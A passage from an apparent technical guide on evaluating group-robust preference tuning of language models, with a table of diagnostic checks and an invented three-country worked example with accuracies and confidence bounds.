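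The worst-group score can also understate a real gain. In a test with six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, originally the worst, by 6.1 points. Accuracy on German fell slightly, making German the new worst, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. Reporting the change for every group avoids this problem.

Marchenko and Somov also found that none of their four significant gains for the originally worst group carried over to two other language models, and three of the eight new results were significant losses. They studied prompts rather than training, but a gain from robust reweighting on one base model could be just as specific to that model.

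### From the result to the next experiment

The table lists the most likely causes of common patterns. Several causes can be present at once, so it makes sense to rule out weak baselines and misleading measures before looking for a mechanism.

| What the developer sees | Likely mechanism | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The gain disappears when the plain run gets a better learning rate | Badly tuned baseline | Tune both methods with the same number of runs |
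| All groups gain, and the robust run's updates are longer | Larger effective step | Match the update sizes |
| The gain shrinks as both runs see more new comparisons | Unfinished training | Continue until the held-out losses level off |
| Another static weighting does as well for every group | Poor original weights | Keep the static weights and repeat with new seeds |
| Training losses trade off, but held-out losses all improve | Less overfitting | Vary the small group's weight and the regularisation, or collect new comparisons |
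| All losses fall, but accuracies stay the same | Changed confidence | Rescale both models' score gaps |
| All win rates rise, and answers are longer | Biased judge | Compare answers of similar length and ask people from each group |
| Random groups give the same gain | An effect unrelated to the groups | Reweight single comparisons without using groups |
| One group loses, and telling the model the group removes the loss | Opposite preferences in a shared model | Use a group-conditioned model or choose the trade-off openly |
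| One group loses even with a group label, but not in a larger model | Too little capacity | Repeat at several model sizes or adapter ranks |
| The gain survives all of these checks | A better solution, perhaps another local minimum | Repeat with new seeds, new annotators and another base model |

An invented example shows how the checks work together. A company tunes a shared model on preference comparisons from three countries, with 70% from P, 20% from Q and 10% from R. It wants to help R and will accept a loss of up to 2 percentage points for any group. It tests each model on 2,000 new comparisons per country and gets these accuracies, in percent.

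| Model | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, default learning rate | 68.0 | 64.5 | 61.0 |
| Robust reweighting, best of six learning rates | 69.2 | 67.0 | 65.5 |
| Plain DPO, best of six learning rates | 69.4 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| Static weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, best of six learning rates | 69.3 | 66.9 | 65.2 |

From the first two rows, every country appears to gain 1.2 to 4.5 points. Compared with the tuned baseline in the third row, P loses 0.2 points, Q gains 1.2 and R gains 2.9. Better tuning accounts for all of P's apparent gain, about half of Q's and a third of R's.

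The robust model and the tuned baseline disagree on 15% of the comparisons, so each difference has a standard error of 0.87 points. The lower bounds are −1.6 for P, −0.2 for Q and +1.5 for R. All three countries pass the non-inferiority test, and R's gain is clearly above zero. The static weights do almost as well, so the company doesn't need to change the weights during training.

The company had also planned to look at age groups within P. Younger people gained 0.6 points, while older people, who provided 600 of the 2,000 comparisons, lost 2.1. The 90% interval for older people ran from −4.7 to +0.5, so the result could have been a serious loss or chance. The company then collected 2,400 more comparisons from older people in P, and the estimate became −1.8, with an interval from −3.1 to −0.5. The result is a trade-off, since part of R's gain comes from a loss to older people in P.

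To find out why, the company adds each person's country and age group to the prompt and trains again. Older people in P are now 0.3 points below the tuned baseline, with a lower bound of −1.6, and R keeps its gain. The model has the same number of parameters as before, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to have been the cause. Older people in P and people in R probably wanted different answers to similar prompts, and the model could not give both when the prompt left out country and age group.
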